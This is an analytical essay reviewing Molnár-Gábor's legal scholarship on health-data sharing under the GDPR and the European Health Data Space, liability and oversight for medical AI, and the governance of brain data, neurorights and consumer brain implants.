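Harmonising rules does not determine how much data sharing the law should allow, because the rules could be equally strict everywhere. Molnár-Gábor (2024), in *Implementing the human right to science in the context of health-related data processing*, looks for an answer in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty of 1966. Article 15 gives everyone the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. States largely ignored this right for decades, and Knoppers and Beauvais (2024), in *Implementing the human right to science in the context of health*, call it a "sleeping beauty". Molnár-Gábor relies on a detailed interpretation published in 2020 by the UN committee that monitors the treaty.

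The right gives states three kinds of duty. They must not obstruct scientific cooperation without good reason. They must protect people from others who violate the right, for example by experimenting on them without informed consent. And they must actively promote science through legislation, funding and infrastructure. States may take time to fully realise the right, but they must begin promptly. Molnár-Gábor infers that building infrastructures for sharing health data is one way to fulfil these duties, and that a state without the means may have to seek help from others.

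The EU is not a party to the treaty, although its member states are. Molnár-Gábor offers several arguments for applying it to EU law anyway. One relies on Article 351 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which protects treaties that countries concluded before they joined. That covers Hungary, which ratified the Covenant in 1974 and joined the EU in 2004, but not Germany, a founding member that ratified only in 1973. She also treats the right to science as customary international law, which would bind the EU directly, but that status is open to dispute. She argues more modestly, and more convincingly, that the Court of Justice draws on member states' treaties when it develops general principles of EU law. This supports reading the GDPR in light of the right to science, but not setting the GDPR aside.

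Molnár-Gábor argues that patients have an interest in both the privacy of their data and its use in research. Lawyers usually weigh the patient's interest in privacy against the researcher's interest in data. A woman with leukaemia, for example, may want to keep her genome confidential but may also benefit if researchers use it to find a better treatment, so refusing to process her data does not automatically protect her.

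Molnár-Gábor concludes from this that the GDPR should not be read as a general ban on processing with a list of exceptions. Many commentators read it that way because processing is lawful only if it meets one of the conditions in Article 6. Article 9 even states that processing genetic data "shall be prohibited" before listing the exceptions. Molnár-Gábor replies that the Charter of Fundamental Rights allows processing on a legal basis and that Article 9 only clarifies that sensitive data need an additional justification. This reading is hard to reconcile with Article 9's wording. The practical difference is also smaller than it first appears, since the hospital needs a legal ground either way.

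Her approach matters more in borderline cases. When deciding whether data are anonymous, she would ask whether identifying someone takes disproportionate effort, not whether it is possible at all. Removing more detail from a dataset may make identification harder but also make the data useless for treating patients, which she counts as a harm to them. But she doesn't give science automatic priority. She still considers limits on sending data abroad justified if surveillance there violates the essence of the right to data protection.

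Her practical proposals include codes of conduct, better coordination between ethics committees, secure environments for analysis and federated methods like those she favoured in 2017. Members of her group have since contributed to papers on two federated systems, DataSHIELD and PADME, listed by Heidelberg University's *Governance of emerging Technologies in Medical Research and Health Care*.

A problem with this argument is that if a patient has an interest in research as well as in privacy, a hospital or a legislator could invoke her interest in research to override her own decision about privacy. Informed consent leaves the choice to her, whereas the European Health Data Space makes her data available unless she objects.

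### Getting data through the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation of 2025, covers both treatment and *secondary use*, meaning the use of health data for purposes other than the one they were collected for. Sellner, Nantcha and Molnár-Gábor (2025), in *Processing Electronic Health Data in the European Health Data Space*, explain how the regulation works and whether the EU had the power to adopt it. Sellner and Nantcha were research assistants at Molnár-Gábor's chair.

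The biggest change from GHGA is that a public authority, called a health data access body, decides who gets the data. Suppose a researcher in Lyon wants to compare the records of leukaemia patients in Germany and Sweden:

1. The researcher finds suitable datasets in an EU catalogue that links the national ones.
2. The researcher sends one application to any access body, which forwards it to the others concerned. In Germany, the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices will probably coordinate the process.
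3. Each body checks that the purpose is allowed, that the data are necessary and proportionate, and that the researcher has a legal basis under the GDPR, the right expertise and safeguards against misuse. National law may also require an ethical assessment. Research and the training of AI systems are allowed, but advertising is not.
4. If the application passes, the body issues a permit for up to ten years and may charge a fee. It provides anonymised data unless the researcher can show that the study needs pseudonymised data.
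5. The body requests the data from the hospital, which has to supply them. Trade secrets are no excuse, although the body must take measures to protect them.
6. The researcher works in a secure processing environment and may download only results that are not personal data. Trying to identify a patient is forbidden.

Some requests can take a shorter route. A member state can designate a hospital as a "trusted data holder", which assesses applications itself and provides the data in its own secure environment, though the access body still issues the permit. Researchers who need only statistics can ask for an anonymised answer.

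The regulation also covers the additional findings that concerned Molnár-Gábor in 2012. The researcher in Lyon must report any significant finding about a patient's health to the access body, which informs the hospital. The hospital then notifies the patient or her doctor as national law provides, which would be impossible if the data were truly anonymous.

The regulation entered into force on 26 March 2025 and generally applies from 26 March 2027. Most rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029, and those on genomic data from March 2031. Sebastian Semmler, who manages TMF, a German association for medical research infrastructure, has warned against expecting quick implementation because much of the work falls to Germany's federal states, according to heise online's *Research with data from e-patient records*.

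### What a patient can refuse

Every member state must let patients opt out of secondary use. If the woman with leukaemia does so, access bodies may not provide her identifiable data under later permits, but research under earlier permits can continue. National law may make exceptions to the opt-out for certain important public purposes. Her hospital keeps her record, and her doctors can still use it. Member states may also offer a separate opt-out that restricts access by other healthcare providers.

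The Commission's original 2022 proposal had no opt-out, and Sellner and colleagues agree with the scholars who criticised this. They regard the later addition of an opt-out as a real improvement in patients' control. But the regulation leaves the design largely to national law, and in late 2025 Germany had not yet created its system. The design matters because an opt-out hidden in an insurer's app would protect fewer patients than asking them at the hospital desk.

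It also works only if patients know about it. The EU's data protection authorities and the health policy scholar Luca Marelli and his colleagues objected that the draft weakened the duty to tell people how their data is used. Sellner and colleagues reply that the legislator amended this part. The access bodies must now publish information about what they do with health data, but this still replaces the individual notice that the GDPR normally requires. The woman could look up how her country uses health records and never receive a letter saying that a researcher in Lyon has hers. The original objection is still a strong one for people who don't follow health policy.

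### How much power the EU has, and what still differs

Sellner and colleagues contribute an analysis of the division of power between the EU and its member states. The EU treaties leave the organisation of healthcare to the member states, yet the regulation requires them to set up new authorities and connect their health systems. The EU based the regulation on its powers over the internal market and data protection. Sellner and colleagues find this dual basis justifiable because different national rules obstruct the movement of health data and digital health products.

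They first call the EU's power to adopt some provisions doubtful, but their detailed analysis is more favourable. They see no infringement in the rules on secondary use, which concern data rather than care. The rules on treatment records intrude further, but the Court of Justice has accepted that countries may have to adjust their health systems so that people can move freely. Their remaining criticism is mainly that the EU should have justified itself better. They welcome that Parliament and the Council removed several powers the Commission had wanted, such as the power to add to the tasks of national access bodies.

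Respecting national powers makes research harder. Under the regulation, countries may no longer demand consent or add other conditions of their own for secondary use of most health data, but genomic data are among the exceptions. In *Genetic Data Sharing in the European Health Data Space*, Lazcoz and Comandé attribute this exception to the member states' failure to agree during the negotiations and call for urgent coordination between them. Access bodies also have discretion in assessing a researcher's legal basis, and countries can set different conditions for sending data outside the EU. The researcher in Lyon may therefore get the German and Swedish patients' hospital records under largely common rules but still need separate consent in one of the two countries to see patients' genomes.

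## Advisory roles and positions on medical AI and neurodata

Molnár-Gábor was advising scientific academies before she became a professor. The DFG's 2020 prize citation mentioned her involvement in two working groups. The group on machine learning was at acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, and the group on the future of medicine was at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities. She joined the Junge Akademie, Germany's academy for early-career researchers, in 2018. Membership lasts five years, so hers should have ended in 2023.

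### The European Group on Ethics

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) has advised the European Commission since 1991. The Commission announced a new line-up of 15 members on 26 January 2022, according to Academia Europaea's *MAEs continue to serve on the European Group on Ethics* (2022). It chose them from 150 candidates, according to GHGA's *Fruzsina Molnár-Gábor appointed to the European Group on Ethics*. Molnár-Gábor was the only academic from Germany in the group, according to Heidelberg University.

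*Commission Decision (EU) 2021/156* (2021) sets out the rules. The European Commission's President appoints the members after an open call, with the help of a three-person selection committee. A term lasts up to three years, and nobody may serve more than three terms. Members get their expenses but no pay, and they meet at least six times a year. They can propose their own topics, but the Commission department that runs the secretariat has to agree. Their discussions are confidential, and they normally adopt texts by consensus. If they vote, members who oppose the text or abstain may attach their reasons under their own names.

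Readers can learn little from a published EGE text about what any one member argued for. Members act in a personal capacity, but the group's independence is limited because the Commission selects them and controls the work programme. The 2021 decision made the group's mandate indefinite, though the EU law scholar Frischhut (2021) pointed out that a later President could change it again.

Little of the group's work in Molnár-Gábor's first term was close to her own field. Prainsack, the chair, lists opinions on crisis management, democracy in the digital age and defending democracy in Europe in *European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies*. Prainsack received another three years in February 2025, according to the University of Vienna's *Barbara Prainsack, Chair of the European Group on Ethics*. Molnár-Gábor's faculty page still listed her as a member in November 2026, almost five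 years after her appointment. That makes a second term likely, but university pages can be out of date.

### When the software is wrong

In a 2020 chapter on doctors, patients and liability, Molnár-Gábor asked who is responsible when a doctor relies on AI and a patient is harmed. For example, a doctor might follow a program's recommendation and give a woman with leukaemia far too high a dose of chemotherapy.

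Under German law, the doctor owes the patient treatment that meets the recognised medical standard, but not a cure. The patient generally has to prove that the doctor fell below that standard and caused her harm. If the program had a good record and the dose looked plausible, the doctor may have done nothing wrong. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable even without fault. But under the law as it stood in 2020, it could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market, or that nobody could have discovered it at the time. These defences apply rather well to a program that keeps learning after the sale.

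Molnár-Gábor concluded that patients mostly bear the risks specific to AI and that the doctor's role remains unclear. As a starting point, she proposed treating the relationship between doctor and patient as an obligation "in a broad sense". German lawyers use this term for everything two parties owe each other, including care and information, rather than a single claim such as payment of a bill. For the woman with leukaemia, this could mean her doctor has to consider whether the program suits a patient like her and tell her about its limits.

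This gives the patient someone she knows to hold to account, but it might ask too much of the doctor. In *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues warn that clinicians could absorb the liability for AI systems they don't control. How serious this problem is depends on how strict the new duties are. If doctors only have to make reasonable checks, a patient whose careful doctor followed a bad recommendation would get nothing from the doctor and would have to turn to the manufacturer.

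The EU has since made that easier. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. If an update under the manufacturer's control caused a defect, the manufacturer can no longer avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it too hard for the patient to prove and her claim is likely to be right. The defence for undiscoverable defects largely remains, and the directive covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

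The law on doctors' liability has changed less. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped victims sue anyone whose negligent use of AI harmed them, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Doctors' liability therefore remains a matter for national law, and Molnár-Gábor's question about the doctor's role is still open.

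### What doctors should check and patients should know

In *Medical AI* (2022), Molnár-Gábor and Giesecke examine what international bodies had told doctors to do at each stage of treatment, from the first conversation to the medical record. They find that this guidance was mostly general and gave few usable answers. For example, it was unclear whether a doctor had to verify a patient's smartwatch readings or only check whether they were plausible. It was also unsettled whether AI had to meet the same medical standard as a doctor or a higher one, and when a doctor could refuse to use it.

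Molnár-Gábor and Giesecke apply a distinction from acatech's 2020 paper on machine learning to opaque systems. In an open-loop system, the output does not feed back into the system, as when a program labels a scan and stops. In a closed-loop system it does, as when an insulin pump measures a patient's blood sugar, gives a dose and then adjusts to the result. Closed-loop systems are harder to explain, so Molnár-Gábor and Giesecke would let the doctor's duty to check vary with the type of system and its influence on the decision. They also note that doctors may check less carefully if they know a system usually performs well.

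Molnár-Gábor and Giesecke are more open to automation than most of the bodies they review. A UNESCO expert group had written that AI should support human decisions, not replace them. The two suggest reconsidering this under narrow conditions, depending on the disease and the application, because automation could relieve the health system. Elsewhere in the chapter, they read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human to make the final decision. That reading is too strict, since the article allows exceptions, including one based on the patient's explicit consent.

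A Council of Europe paper called for telling patients when AI interacts with them during treatment. Molnár-Gábor and Giesecke doubt that this creates a duty to mention every use of AI, however small. They do take patients' consent to data processing seriously. If a system changes as it learns, nobody can tell a patient in advance what it will do with her data. Molnár-Gábor described much the same difficulty for genomes in 2012. One remedy is *dynamic consent*, where the patient agrees step by step as treatment goes on. It requires a system for contacting her each time, and it doesn't solve the problem of deletion, since removing her records may not remove what a model has already learned from them.

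The AI Act, an EU regulation of 2024, answers some of these questions. It classes most AI that works as or in a medical device as high-risk. Manufacturers must design such a system so that people can oversee it, and must explain its limits to the hospital. The hospital must assign competent staff to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

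The Act does much less to protect the patient's right to know. It requires that people be told when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, but only for a separate list of uses, which includes software that ranks emergency patients by urgency but not medical devices in general. The woman with leukaemia would have to be told about AI used in the emergency queue, but whether she is told about the AI that read her scan depends on national medical law.

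### Doctors writing rules for doctors

Molnár-Gábor and Giesecke want the World Medical Association (WMA) to write the missing guidance. The WMA is a private federation of 115 national medical associations, founded in 1947 in response to the crimes of Nazi doctors. This is a change of emphasis for Molnár-Gábor, who argued in 2012 for staying with UNESCO despite its weaknesses.

The reason is how guidance reaches doctors. UNESCO addresses its declarations to states, which may ignore them. A WMA text can enter the German Medical Association's model code and, from there, the codes of the regional medical chambers. Every doctor in Germany must belong to a chamber and follow its code. The WMA's texts can also influence what courts regard as the medical standard.

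The chapter also describes problems within the World Medical Association (WMA) itself. Only nine of its 27 council members came from Asia and one from Africa. National associations get extra votes based on how many members they have paid dues for, and the WMA does not automatically consult other professions. Molnár-Gábor and Giesecke recommend involving nurses and listening more to members outside Europe and America.

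The chapter gives less attention to the conflict of interest in having doctors write this guidance. The guidance would determine how thoroughly doctors must check AI and what they must tell patients, and courts could then use it to decide whether a doctor was negligent. Doctors know the work best, but patients would have good reason to want a say in the rules. World Medical Association decisions would also take effect in Germany less automatically than the chapter suggests, because neither the German Medical Association nor the regional chambers have to adopt them.

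### Whose scans train the algorithms

Molnár-Gábor co-wrote *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) with 36 others, and is the only one of the 37 who gives a law faculty as her address. To judge whether a system suits a particular patient, a doctor needs to know whose data its developers used. In medical imaging, much of the testing takes place in competitions, where teams run their algorithms on the same images and the organisers rank the results. Other researchers then reuse the images for years. The paper examines 249 competitions held between 2018 and 2023, with 458 tasks in total. Thirty observers recorded the characteristics of each dataset in a double-blind procedure.

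The data came mostly from rich countries. Seventy per cent of tasks used data from the United States and 1 per cent from Africa. Relative to population, North America was overrepresented about sixteenfold. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which is expensive, appeared in 35 per cent of tasks, while ultrasound was rare compared with its use in hospitals. Only 30 per cent of tasks reported the patients' sex, and 5 per cent described their ages in enough detail.

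Organisers made 81 per cent of the datasets public, but often required registration or approval. Among the 398 tasks whose licensing the team could interpret, only 20 per cent had no obvious inconsistency, and 38 per cent showed signs of breaking licence rules. The usual reasons were that different sources listed different licences for the same data, or that there was no licence. For 18 per cent of tasks, the licence banned "derivatives", and it's unclear whether a trained AI model counts as one.

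The geographical figures show a risk more than a harm, because Reinke and colleagues did not test whether algorithms from these competitions perform worse on patients elsewhere. World population is also a crude basis for comparison, because a competition can only use scans that hospitals have taken and stored. The licensing results are more directly useful, since a research group without a clear licence may be unable to use the data safely. But the team worked from public information and did not review each case legally, so they call the cases only "potentially" non-compliant.

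### Brain data

Molnár-Gábor's work on genomes began with incidental findings, and brain recordings raise a similar problem. She wrote *Towards a Governance Framework for Brain Data* (Ienca, Fins and colleagues, 2021) with 19 others, including her former supervisor Vöneky and the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste. The paper, which appeared in *Neuroethics* in 2022, defines brain data as quantitative data about the structure, activity and function of the human brain.

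The paper mentions Chinese factories that monitor workers' brain activity to adjust the pace of production. An employer there might use an EEG headset, which records electrical signals from the scalp, to check whether a worker is tired, but the same recording might contain early signs of dementia. The worker can't stop his brain from producing the signal the way he can keep quiet about a worry. Some devices can also stimulate the brain, so they may influence the person wearing them.

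Ienca and colleagues argue that the GDPR would cover such a worker imperfectly if he were in Europe. The law requires a specific purpose for the data, but no current technology can record only the signals that serve that purpose. The headset is not a medical device, so its recordings may not count as health data and may get less protection. Companies might also rely on the GDPR's research exemption. And the GDPR does not cover anonymous data, although someone might later identify the person behind a brain recording. This last gap is smaller than they imply, because the GDPR's test for anonymity is strict.

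Molnár-Gábor and Giesecke's framework combines binding law, ethical guidelines and other soft law, responsible design by developers, and human rights. Critics object to building rules around the brain at all. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026) proposes rules that apply whenever someone infers a person's mental state, whatever data they use. For example, Molnár-Gábor and Giesecke's chapter describes an app under development at MIT that looks for depression in the way people speak. A law limited to brain recordings would not cover it. However, an authority can more easily establish that a device records the brain than decide what counts as inferring a mental state, as *Governing Mental-State Inference* acknowledges.

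How much anyone can read from a brain also matters. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) reviews attempts to reconstruct what people imagine from their brain activity. The best systems chose correctly between two options about 78 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The participants cooperated, repeated the task many times and imagined things the researchers had specified. This is far from reading an unwilling employee's thoughts, though detecting tiredness or illness doesn't require reading thoughts.

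### New rights or old ones

Some scholars want to add "neurorights" to the list of human rights. *Neurorights* lists the usual four as cognitive liberty (deciding about one's own mental processes), mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity, which protects a person's identity over time. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it. According to *Seeing Without Seeing*, Chile's Supreme Court applied the provision to a consumer EEG device two years later.

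In *Minding Rights* (2023), Ligthart, Ienca and colleagues, including Molnár-Gábor, looked for a minimal shared understanding of mental privacy, mental integrity and cognitive liberty. They observed that people who use these terms often start from different philosophical and legal assumptions without stating them. A shared understanding is useful because two countries could otherwise both protect "mental integrity" but define it differently, though it doesn't by itself settle whether anyone needs new rights.

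In *Novel Neurorights*, the legal scholar Bublitz (2022) argued against the proposed neurorights because they would devalue human rights by multiplying them, treat the brain as more special than it is and lack a basis in legal scholarship. He would develop existing rights instead. *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment* describes this as the dominant position, at least for the protection of individuals. Bublitz nonetheless helped write *Minding Rights*, which is easier to understand as an attempt to define the terms than as a campaign for new rights.

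### A pause for consumer brain implants

Molnár-Gábor's later work with Bublitz relies on existing rights but asks for strict rules. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, a paper by six authors including her, concerns brain implants for healthy people. Companies such as Neuralink are testing implants on people with disabilities, but Neuralink also wants to offer them to the general population. The paper makes three proposals:

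- Manufacturers should have to put every such implant through a "Mental Impact Assessment" before selling it. This would test for effects on thinking and emotion under realistic conditions, including subtle ones that ordinary clinical trials may miss.
- Until such an assessment exists and regulators have resolved the other ethical problems, nobody should put these implants on the market.
- Governments should ban them for children.

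Bublitz and colleagues base this on the rights to privacy, health and mental integrity. An implant that stimulates the brain bypasses the senses, so the user has less control over what reaches the brain. The long-term effects are largely unknown. Smartphones spread before anyone understood their effects on attention, and restricting a product is much harder once millions depend on it. People might also feel forced to get an implant to keep up at work. Non-medical devices that stimulate the brain from outside the skull are already in the highest risk class under EU law, but lawmakers deferred the decision on implants.

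The authors concede that moratoria have a mixed record and that some have held back innovation unduly. They consider that risk acceptable here because they see no pressing need for the products. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards an EU neurotechnology strategy* points to a drawback they discuss less. It regards neurotechnology as a strategic asset and says early movers can set standards and attract talent and data. If Europe alone adopted a moratorium, companies elsewhere might set those standards.

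Ending the moratorium would also be difficult. The assessment is supposed to show how implants affect healthy people in everyday life, but few healthy people would have one during the moratorium. The paper suggests learning from patients, yet it also warns that results from patients may not carry over to consumers. Trials with healthy volunteers could fill the gap, but an ethics committee would have to approve brain surgery on people who don't need it. The moratorium could therefore last much longer than the paper's estimate of "years" for the assessment. That would make it closer to a ban, though this may be acceptable for a product few people need.

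In a 2025 paper, Molnár-Gábor, Bublitz and the neuroethicist Philipp Kellmeyer argue that brain stimulation may be a "subliminal technique" under the AI Act. The Act bans AI systems that use such techniques if they materially distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A stimulator that secretly made users spend more might be banned. One that slowly weakened their concentration without steering their decisions probably would not, so the ban can't replace testing.

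### The EGE's statement on neuro-AI

On 8 September 2026 the EGE published a statement, *Governing Neuro-AI*. Molnár-Gábor was probably still a member, but the recommendations are the group's. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026), the EGE wants regulators to look beyond individual devices and their users' privacy to the systems through which companies and researchers collect, combine and reuse neurodata.

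The reason is partly the arrival of *brain foundation models*, which are large AI models trained on many people's brain recordings and adaptable to different tasks. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) warns that they could encourage companies to collect brain data on a large scale and trade in it, and reports that some already advertise "brain data as a service". If a man buys a headset to improve his sleep and its maker sells the recordings to a developer, an insurer could later use the developer's model to assess people who never owned a headset. Stricter consent rules for the headset would do little to protect those people.

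The EGE recommends that EU data protection law better protect neurodata and conclusions drawn from them. It also recommends protecting people when others use such conclusions in important decisions, developing brain foundation models responsibly, and building public capacity to govern these models. It calls for a "fitness check" of the EU rules that apply to neuro-AI.

Including conclusions as well as recordings partly addresses the concerns of critics who want to regulate mental-state inference from any source. But the protection still seems to depend on the data coming from a brain. If the insurer instead inferred depression from recorded phone calls, the customer could suffer the same harm without the additional protection.
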